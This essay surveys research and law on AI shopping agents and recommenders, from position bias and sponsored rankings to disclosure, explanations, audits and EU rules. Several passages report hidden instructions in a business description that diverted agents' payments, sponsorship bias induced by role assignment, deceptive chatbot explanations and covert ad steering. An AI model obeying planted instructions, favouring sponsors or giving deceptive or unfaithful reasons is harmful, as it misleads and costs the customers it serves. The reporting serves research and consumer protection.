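When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did the shopping, a place in the top row helped a seller about as much as halving the price. This is odd because the agents received the entire page as a single picture and, unlike Expedia's visitors, didn't have to scroll. They still favoured certain positions when they were given a plain text list instead, and telling them to ignore position made little difference.

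The agents also missed some easy bargains. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. Such mistakes were rarer with larger price differences and in newer models, but an update could also bring a new bias. Between its preview and its official release, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row.

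People have biases too, and Allouah and colleagues did not run the same test on human shoppers. But human shoppers differ from one another, while everyone who uses the same agent gets roughly the same bias. In some categories, a model never chose certain brands.

Sellers can exploit the way AI shopping agents respond to product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In a quarter of the tests, the product's share of purchases rose significantly, in one case by 23.6 percentage points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites another experiment, ABxLab, that found large and predictable shifts in agents' choices when researchers changed prices, ratings, order or wording.

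### The first offer and the fake deal

In some markets, sellers may also have agents. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), simulated such a market. Each customer's agent searched for a restaurant or contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one.

Bansal and colleagues calculated a customer's gain as the value of the order minus its price, and they gave an order no value unless it met every requirement. A customer who values a meal with outdoor seating at $22 gains $12 from a suitable $10 meal, but loses $10 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

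Agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. Position in the search results mattered much less. The stronger models chose about equally among three identical businesses regardless of their order. This seems to conflict with the mock-shop experiment, but the tasks were different. In the simulated market, an agent could accept a suitable offer as soon as it arrived, before it had others to compare.

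A customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if the later ones are no better. But taking it rewards a business for answering quickly instead of cooking well. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it also partly explains why agents did worse when they had more businesses to choose from, even though considering more options is supposed to be their main advantage. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, and 44 percent with GPT-5, though GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning.

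When the search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every dishonest tactic that Bansal and colleagues tried, including fake awards and hidden instructions in a restaurant's description. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

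Agents have improved a great deal since these 2025 models, but not all of them shop carefully. In November, *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reported on nine models sent Christmas shopping 6,156 times. Only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. If each model made the same number of attempts, the other eight bought it about 42 percent of the time on average. The choice of agent evidently matters a lot, and most customers have no way to compare agents.

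### Whom the agent works for

In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, a "Sponsored" tag on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time lowered that figure to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's own endorsement, raised it from 10 percent to between 19.9 and 42.6 percent. An operator that wants to steer agents would therefore do better to hand out badges than to sell labelled ads, unless the ad also buys a place in the top row.

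Being wary of sponsored labels helps only when ads carry them. In a November 2026 census, *Ads for Agents* found evidence of advertising on only 0.57 percent of about 101,000 openly accessible services that agents can call on. But of the 6,499 ads it examined, only 9.3 percent had an explicit sponsored label. Even then, the label goes to the model, and the customer sees it only if the model passes it on.

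An agent's role may also matter. Allouah and colleagues told models to act as a personal shopping assistant, and the models penalised sponsored products. The chatbots that Wu and colleagues tested worked for a flight site with sponsors, and most of them usually favoured the sponsored flight. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the role was responsible. Wadi and Ma (2026), cited by Li, tested this more directly by varying whom a shopping agent worked for. Their title, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For? Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders*, states their conclusion. Customers therefore have reason to be more careful with a shop's agent than with their own.

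### How an accurate shortlist can leave a buyer worse off

An assistant with no sponsors and no errors can still lead someone to a worse purchase. Guo and colleagues show how this can happen in a model with three products of high, middle and low quality. Without AI, buyers see only the two products the platform sells. An AI assistant can also find the third elsewhere. It has accurate data on each buyer's preferences and shows the two products that are best for that buyer.

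Buyers in the model compare two products and give full weight to either price or quality, whichever differs more proportionally, and less weight to the other.

In this example, someone is buying a vacuum cleaner, and the prices are invented to follow the model's rules. Price stands out in both comparisons, so the buyer counts only 80 percent of what each product is worth to them.

| Vacuum cleaner | Worth to the buyer | Price without the assistant | Price with the assistant | True gain without the assistant | True gain with the assistant |
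|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $200 | $130 | $120 | $70 | $80 |
| Middle | $120 | not shown | $55 | none | $65 |
| Basic | $60 | $20 | $15 | $40 | $45 |

Without the assistant, the buyer compares the premium and basic models. The premium model seems to offer a gain of 0.8 × $200 − $130 = $30, and the basic model 0.8 × $60 − $20 = $28. The buyer picks the premium model and actually gains $200 − $130 = $70.

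The assistant correctly shortlists the premium and middle models, in that order. The premium model now seems to offer the buyer $40 and the middle one $41, so the buyer switches to the middle model and actually gains $65. That is $5 less than before, even though both of the original products became cheaper and the best one was at the top of the shortlist.

The switch happens because the buyer dwells on price and will pay no more than 80 cents for each extra dollar of value. The premium model costs $110 more than the basic one and is worth $140 more, or 79 cents per extra dollar of value, so the buyer prefers it to the basic model. It costs $65 more than the middle model and is worth $80 more, or 81 cents per extra dollar, so the buyer prefers the middle model to it.

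Only some buyers lose in this way. Guo and colleagues find that the assistant leaves buyers as a group better off when the platform sells the premium and basic products, as here. That benefit is less certain when the platform sells the premium and middle products. The assistant then shows the middle product to some buyers beside the premium one and to others beside the basic one, but the middle product's maker must charge both groups the same price. The maker may stop trying to sell to the second group and charge the first group more, which lets the premium product's price rise too.

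An agent that picks the product itself would choose the premium vacuum at $120 and avoid the buyer's mistake. But prices would then rise, because buyers who focus on price force sellers to compete on it, and an agent that gives quality its full weight eases that pressure. In some versions of the model, prices rise enough to leave buyers as a group worse off than with no AI.

The model also assumes that the agent always finds the best product, but the agents in the experiments did not always do so. Asking the customer to approve each purchase would catch only some of the agents' mistakes. If an agent picked the middle vacuum cleaner because of its place on the page, the customer would see a $55 machine worth $120 to them and have good reason to approve it.

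## What labels, explanations and a choice of algorithm achieve

A customer who has to approve a hotel or vacuum cleaner that software picked needs a way to judge the choice. Operators and regulators mostly propose labels on options whose sellers have paid, explanations of recommendations, and a choice between ranking algorithms. All three leave the decision with the user, so they help only if the user can use them to decide better.

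### What disclosure did to advisers and their clients

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the wary follower knows the exact size of the adviser's bias and so can correct for it. A "Sponsored" label on a hotel listing shows only the direction of the bias. A traveller has to notice the label, guess how far the payment moved the hotel up the list, and mark it down by about that much. The label also fails if the operator responds by moving the hotel even further up.

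Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or clients. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and suggested a value. Clients saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read the suggestion and made their own estimate. Clients always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the client's estimate was too high. For half of the advisers paid for high estimates, large bold type under the suggestion disclosed the incentive.

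| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

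Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Clients moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than they did without disclosure, and even that increase could have been due to chance. Their errors were larger with disclosure, and the drop in their earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may strategically inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. They may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. The same three researchers later tested both mechanisms and found that each can make advice more biased (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*).

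People tend to underestimate how much money is in a jar of coins, so inflated advice partly cancelled the clients' own mistake. With disclosure, the average estimate was within two cents of the true average, although individual estimates were less accurate. A client who sensibly discounted the advice could easily end up further from the right answer.

A second experiment in the dissertation removed this problem by using four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. The 261 participants stayed in the same pairs for four rounds, and clients received detailed facts about each house. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it, while those paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Clients now discounted the advice significantly, which generally brought their estimates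 closer to the true price. But Cain reports that disclosure affected what each side earned in much the same way as in the first experiment.

Clients may discount too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to raise or lower their answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

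Other experiments are more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these are unrealistic, because disclosure works best when an experiment makes it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A traveller who sees a "Sponsored" label can't be sure of that, since the hotel may be good. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

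It is uncertain how much of this applies to software. Labels could still ease the consciences of the people who set a ranking formula's weights. Strategic exaggeration doesn't depend on conscience. If labels cut bookings by a tenth at hotels that pay for placement, an operator can experiment to find how much higher to rank those hotels to win the bookings back. In the e-book experiment, more than half of the people chose a promoted book despite labels, but the experiment could not detect this kind of response by an operator because the researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions.

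### Explanations a person can check

An explanation can help someone catch a mistake or just make the recommendation sound better. A traveller with a map can check "This hotel is 400 metres from the station", but can't look up whether "This hotel is a great match for your trip" is true.

Early experiments found little benefit from explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. Adding highlights of the words behind the answer gave 88 percent, and adding explanations written by an expert brought no significant improvement. On the beer reviews and the law questions,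 explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception. There, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied when explanations are more likely to help people reject wrong advice. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. For some participants it also drew its route on the maze, and when the exit was wrong the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted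 fewer wrong exits.

The likely reason is that the AI's route saves effort only when the maze is large. Solving a small maze takes about as long as tracing the route. Solving a large one is slow, while spotting where the route crosses a wall is still fairly quick. In further experiments, people relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more. This fits the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, since checking takes less effort with a good explanation.

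*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) is the best recent comparison of the two kinds of explanation. In its main experiment, 308 Americans each answered eight obscure yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot whose answers were wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

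| What came with the answer | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed the chatbot when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, which is probably why bare wrong answers persuaded more people than bare right ones.)

Explanations made people follow the chatbot more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Only 22 to 28 percent of people opened a source when they had the chance. If the people who opened one account for the whole ten-point drop in accepted errors, more than a third of them changed their answer.

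The figures in the table suggest that an explanation alone still leads to more correct answers than sources alone if the chatbot is wrong less than about a quarter of the time. Adding sources to an explanation increased correct answers at least slightly, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. But these sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas an operator that wanted to steer people could link to pages that favour its sponsor.

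Some of the wrong explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People did better when the explanation contained a contradiction like this. So a bad explanation can help readers who check its claims against its own numbers.

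### Persuasive explanations for false answers

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict on each headline, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could revise their rating. Half of the participants also saw a reason for the verdict, written by GPT-3, an early language model. Wrong verdicts with a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than wrong verdicts alone, and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points more.

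Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference could reflect where people started on the scale rather than how persuasive deceptive explanations are. If people's initial ratings were roughly right, they had more room to move away from the truth than toward it. For example, someone who already rates a false headline 2 out of 5 can move only one point toward the truth but three points away from it.

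Scoring well on a test of careful thinking did not clearly protect people. Bad logic did make a difference. When the stated reason did not support the verdict even if true, people believed false headlines about 0.35 points less than when it did. Flawed logic made no significant difference for true headlines. (The original preprint, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also covered trivia. One of its sample "deceptive" explanations, that an aircraft's black box is bright orange, is true. The 2025 results use only the headlines.)

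*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer experiment with more than 200 people. Participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones. Most based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or their view of the AI.

### True reasons that leave out the payment

A biased system doesn't need to give a false reason. In the first example, about two Lisbon hotels, the site adds its commission to a suitability score. Suppose that score is the sum of three parts.

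| Part of the score | Hotel A | Hotel B | Hotel B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.28 | 0.30 | +0.02 |
| Guest reviews | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Price | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Commission payment | 0.10 | 0.18 | +0.08 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.94 | +0.04 |

The site puts Hotel B first and explains that it is close to the station. This is true, as the traveller can confirm on a map, and location is the largest part of Hotel B's score. The reason is also sound, since a good location does count in a hotel's favour, so training in spotting bad arguments would not help the traveller.

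But location gave Hotel B a lead of only 0.02. The payment gave it 0.08, and without the payment Hotel A would have come first by 0.04. To understand why one hotel beat another, the traveller needs to know what would have changed the order, and the largest part of the winner's score may not show this. The explanation can omit the payment without anyone at the site intending it, if the software that writes explanations picks the biggest item from a list of facts about the hotel and the payment is not on that list.

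### Whether a chatbot's reasons are the real ones

A chatbot's stated reasons do not reliably explain what produced its answer. The way researchers prepared the experiments above shows this. Danry and colleagues gave GPT-3 a headline and had it complete either "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the researchers asked ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct. In both cases the model wrote plausible reasons for a conclusion that somebody else had already chosen, so those reasons cannot have led to it.

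A chatbot that works through a problem in writing before it answers may well use what it has written, so its reasons are not always invented afterwards. But Fan and colleagues cite several studies that document unfaithful explanations, and a user who sees only the finished paragraph can't tell whether its explanation is faithful. The chatbot may also be unable to report some influences. If separate software raises the odds of one hotel's name while the chatbot is writing, as in the laboratory method *AdSteer*, the chatbot has no instruction to report even if the user asks.

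The user can still check the facts in the explanation, which is often enough to catch an error. Checking them helps much less against steering, because the facts may all be right.

### An experiment on choosing the algorithm

Users who can't correct a biased ranking could perhaps switch to a better one. Some researchers have proposed requiring large platforms to offer several recommendation systems, and the social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to different feeds. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether people can tell which algorithm serves them.

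The options were lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with stated probabilities. Schleef compares them to products with different spreads of user ratings, where a hotel with only four-star reviews is a safer bet than one with a mixture of fives and ones. Lotteries also let Schleef measure each person's preferences. Participants first named the sure amount they would value as much as an even chance of $10 or nothing. Someone who names $5 is neutral about risk, someone who names $3 dislikes it, and someone who names $7 enjoys it. Schleef used the answer to calculate how much each person would value any lottery.

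Two algorithms then ranked lotteries from sets of 20 and displayed the top ten. The first ranked them purely by their value to the participant. The second, the "platform algorithm", also counted what a lottery would cost the platform:

score = value to the participant − average payout / $10

Value runs from 0 (a certain $0) to 1 (a certain $10). For the person who named $3, a certain $5 has a value of about 0.67 and scores 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17. An even chance of $5 or $10 has a value of about 0.84 and scores 0.84 − 0.75 = 0.09. The platform algorithm therefore ranks the certain $5 above the even chance of $5 or $10, although the even chance never pays less and pays twice as much half the time.

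The main results come from 284 Americans who made ten choices with each of two algorithms, shown in random order and labeled only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". They chose the top lottery 21.3 percent of the time with the platform's algorithm and 44.6 percent with the other. They also tended to choose about two places further down the platform's list. So they noticed, at some level, that the top of that list was worse, and partly protected themselves.

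People still did worse with the platform algorithm. For those near the middle of the risk scale, it reduced the average payout of the chosen lottery by about 70 cents, from around $6. Schleef estimates the loss at 57 cents after allowing for attitudes to risk. People with stronger feelings about risk lost less, because the platform algorithm at least gave them the type of lottery they liked. By the same estimates, someone who named $3 lost about 21 cents per choice. Choices took 18 seconds on average with either algorithm, so the better one did not save time.

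Participants then received $1 and could spend it to influence which algorithm they would get for ten final choices. Spending nothing gave them an even chance of either. Raising the chance of one by a percentage point cost 2 cents, so certainty cost the whole dollar. On average, people spent 14 cents more on the better algorithm than on the worse one, equivalent to raising its probability from 50 to 57 percent. The amount they paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from the better algorithm in the earlier rounds.

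Schleef concludes that people do not reliably identify or price the better algorithm, and that offering a choice may not be enough to protect them. The first conclusion is hard to establish from these payments. Only one of the ten final choices could count toward a participant's pay, so the better algorithm was worth well under a dollar to anyone, but at these prices it had to be worth more than $2 to justify spending anything. A participant who understood everything would therefore have left the slider in the middle, just like one who had noticed nothing. Letting participants choose between the two algorithms at no charge would have tested more clearly whether they can tell them apart.

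The result for pricing is more convincing. Raising the chance of avoiding a 57-cent loss by seven percentage points is worth about 4 cents, but people paid 14 cents for it. The experiment compares how people fared under the two algorithms but doesn't measure whether having the choice left them better off overall.

A real choice must also be easy to find, and it must last. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a Dutch court case in which the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that the option of a feed not based on profiling was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram. The group also said that the apps switched back to the profiled feed when a user reopened them or moved between sections.

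### What a traveller can use while booking

Sources and checkable facts come closest to what people without special knowledge can use when choosing. Opening a link or a map takes seconds and doesn't require knowing how the ranking works. But sources and facts protect mainly against errors, and most people in the experiment did not open the links. Asking a chatbot for a neutral table before it recommends anything is similarly easy and also exposes some steering, provided the table includes the better option.

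A label such as "Sponsored" is quicker to read but harder to use. The traveller would need to know how much the payment affected the hotel's ranking, and they can't work that out from experience or common sense. "Would be 14th without payment" would be far more useful, because the traveller could then scroll to the hotels that would have come first.

Choosing an algorithm demands the most of users. Schleef's participants made 20 choices in quick succession, with every probability on the screen, before they had to decide between the two algorithms. A traveller who books two hotels a year would need ten years to make 20 choices, and would see much less information each time. An outside organisation could compare the algorithms and publish which one finds better hotels at lower prices. Travellers would then only need to read the result, but the organisation would first need access to the system.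 Checking that a hotel really would have been 14th also requires that access.

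## What outside audits and legal duties can reach

To check a claim such as "would be 14th without payment", an outside organisation has to find out how changing the payment affects the ranking. It can query the system through its own accounts, collect what real users saw, or obtain the operator's records. All three are audits, meaning tests of a system by someone other than its operator, but they can prove quite different things.

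### Test accounts

An auditor can set up pairs of accounts that differ only in one respect, such as home address, and run the same hotel search on both at the same moment. The results will differ slightly anyway, because rooms sell out and sites keep testing new designs, so the auditor also compares pairs of identical accounts. If the accounts with different addresses consistently differ more than the identical ones do, the address is the likely cause.

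The audit method depends on changing one thing at a time, but the August 2026 audit of ChatGPT's ads could not fully separate users' neighbourhoods from the topics they discussed.

Some booking sites offer hotels better placement on chosen dates in return for a higher commission. An auditor of such a site would most like to vary how much each hotel pays, but only the hotels can do that. The auditor could recruit fifty hotels, have each pay more on randomly chosen days, and record where it ranked. This would measure how much the payment affects ranking without access to the site's code.

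Chatbots are harder to test because their answers vary. Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain hotel in 40 percent of conversations, and an auditor suspects that the share rises to 45 percent once the hotel starts advertising. By the formula used earlier for weekly choices, the auditor would need about 1,530 conversations before the advertising starts and as many afterwards to detect that rise. Testing 20 kinds of traveller separately would take about 61,000 conversations in total.

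Conversations also branch. If a user has three plausible replies at each turn, five turns produce 243 possible conversations, and a fixed script covers only one. A new account also lacks the months of past chats that a chatbot with memory can use to tailor its advice.

If the operator updates the model halfway through, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the update and the advertising. GPT-4o's results in the repeated flight experiment suggest that such changes can be large. Hotels that never advertise can serve as a comparison, but only if the update affects both groups of hotels in the same way.

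### Data from volunteers

Researchers can study real users, who have the histories that test accounts lack, by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that sends back copies of the recommendations they see. These copies show what the system recommended to people, including any tailoring that an auditor would not have thought to test for.

A browser extension that records what people are shown usually can't reveal why they were shown it. If travellers with expensive phones see expensive hotels, the site may have guessed that they are rich, or they may have booked expensive hotels before. An extension can settle such questions if it also changes something at random. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did this for *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study of the controls that YouTube gives people for rejecting videos. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension randomly chose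 which kind of feedback, if any, to send to YouTube. Even the most effective control prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations.

People who volunteer for data-donation studies are probably more suspicious of technology than most. Browser extensions also miss what happens in phone apps. The chatbot conversations in which steering could do the most harm are often about illness or debt, and people may not want to donate them.

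Operators can also obstruct outside audits. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using a browser extension to study political ads, citing users' privacy.

### The operator's own records

Regulators who can demand documents get the best evidence. Documents obtained this way showed how Trivago's formula weighed payments and what Schwab knew about its cash holdings. An outsider could not have worked out either from what appeared on the screen.

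Access to the running system is better still, because an investigator can set every payment to zero and rank the hotels again, which would settle the "14th without payment" claim. For a chatbot, the investigator can run the same conversations with and without the line about sponsors in the system prompt.

Legal enforcement is slow because a regulator normally needs some reason for suspicion before it demands information, and then it has to litigate. An Australian court set Trivago's penalty in 2022, more than five years after the start of the period it had examined. Outside tests provide weaker evidence, but they are quick and can give a regulator that reason for suspicion.

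### What operators must disclose

Since May 2022, EU consumer law has banned search results that conceal paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A site that lets people search offers from several sellers must also state the main parameters of its ranking and their relative importance. The invented Lisbon site, which adds a hotel's commission payment to its suitability score, would have to tell travellers that both count and which counts for more, but it wouldn't have to publish the formula.

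Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires all but the smallest platforms to explain their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. They must state the most significant criteria the systems use, the reasons for those criteria's relative importance, and any options users have for changing them.

Duties to list a recommendation system's main parameters are looser than the US airline rule of 1984, which gave anyone who asked the right to know the weight of every criterion. A general list also doesn't explain why a site recommends a particular hotel, and operators don't always provide one. Fabbri found that Facebook's page for the main parameters of its notification recommendations appeared blank before an update in March 2025.

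Enforcement has at least made some hotel sites more candid. In 2019, Booking.com, Expedia, Trivago and three others promised the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that they would make clear when payments affected how they ranked hotels and stop giving false impressions of how popular a hotel was.

### An option without profiling, and data for researchers

Article 38 of the DSA applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Booking.com. For each recommendation system, they must offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's preferences or behaviour. This limits steering that adapts to each person, but not steering based on payments, since a list made without profiling can still put the best-paying hotel first.

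The District Court of Amsterdam was the first court to apply these provisions, in Bits of Freedom's case against Meta. Fabbri dates the ruling to 2 October 2025. The court largely agreed with the group's complaints and ordered Meta to address them.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can ask the largest platforms, through a national regulator, for internal data to study "systemic risks". These include risks to consumer protection, so a study of how payments affect hotel rankings might qualify. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025. This access could remove much of the delay, because researchers don't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

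In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine also covered X's blue checkmark, which had once meant that X had verified an account but was now available for anyone to buy. The Commission found that this design deceived users, in breach of Article 25.

### The duty not to deceive or manipulate

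Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it doesn't apply to practices that the EU's older consumer and data protection laws already cover, and those practices include much of what a shop does to get someone to buy.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the technique to distort behaviour. But the technique must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that talks a person in financial distress into a payday loan might meet that test,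 but one that costs a traveller an extra €20 on a hotel almost certainly would not.

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act is better suited to small losses. It bans deceptive practices, which are those likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. It also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

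Two FTC cases resemble the problems described so far. LendEDU, a website that ranked student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 in 2020 after the FTC alleged that it had sold places in rankings it called objective. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million in 2022 over messages telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards. For many of these offers, almost a third of applicants were turned down. Its own A/B tests had shown that "pre-approved" attracted more clicks than "excellent odds". The FTC therefore had evidence, of a kind most investigators don't find, that the company chose the misleading phrase because it worked.

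Section 5 of the FTC Act has weak penalties. The FTC generally can't obtain a civil penalty for a first violation, and the $1 billion penalty in the Amazon Prime settlement was imposed under a separate law about online subscriptions.

### Who answers for a mistake

These duties mostly concern deception. People can also hold an operator responsible for an innocent error, if they discover it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim a bereavement discount once they had flown. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

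According to Moody (2026), the Regional Court of Munich similarly treated a Google AI Overview as Google's own statement and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims that tied two publishers to scams. The overview had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the pages it linked to. The court's reasoning makes it harder for an operator to blame its sources.

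The passenger and the publishers both knew what the software had got wrong. Liability helps far less when a chatbot leaves out the best hotel, because neither the traveller nor the hotel is likely to find out about the omission.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a much broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on it. The proposal would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against unfair selling, and re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives two reasons for using a regulation. A regulation would replace 27 national versions of the rules, and it would let the Commission enforce them itself in some cross-border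 cases.

Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this closes the gap in Article 25 of the DSA, because it covers every trader with an online interface. The ban also depends on a design's likely effect, so if the wording survives, a regulator should be able to act against a misleading message that emerged from a series of A/B tests without showing that anyone meant to mislead.

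A proposed EU blacklist would make ten dark patterns illegal in all circumstances, so a regulator would not have to show their effect. The ban would cover fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The Commission could add practices to the list without a new law.

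The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (BEUC, 2026) cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97 percent of the most popular websites and apps. That is far above the 11 percent in Mathur and colleagues' study, which included thousands of smaller shops and missed most visual tricks.

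The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. The deterrent effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an operator's hidden bias in its recommendations adds 2 percent to its revenue for three years, at no extra cost. The operator gains 6 percent of a year's turnover, which equals the maximum fine. If it has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most 1.5 percent of a year's turnover. (This example uses invented figures and leaves out refunds and bad publicity.) Better audits, by raising the chance of detection, would therefore deter companies as much as a higher maximum fine would.

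### What critics of the proposal object to

Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing EU law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are partly right, because the old directive already bans many misleading practices. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, accepts this but argues that the practices spread anyway because regulators needed complex legal assessments to prove that a practice was unfair. A blacklist of banned practices is a sensible answer to that problem.

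Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains instead that the proposal still leaves people to protect themselves. For addictive features such as autoplay, it mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Defaults and extra clicks strongly affect what people do, so many users will probably never find the switch.

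The proposal also restricts personalised steering less than the Commission's own impact assessment recommended. The assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The proposal's ban covers only minors and especially sensitive data, such as health information. Article 10 would be the main constraint on a site that shows stock warnings to adults who tend to hurry.

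In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to update the list of digital practices, but want that power to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. They leave open whether the proposal would protect people well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

The rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force. They would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest, according to a timeline cited in Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*.

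### Agents that must stop and ask

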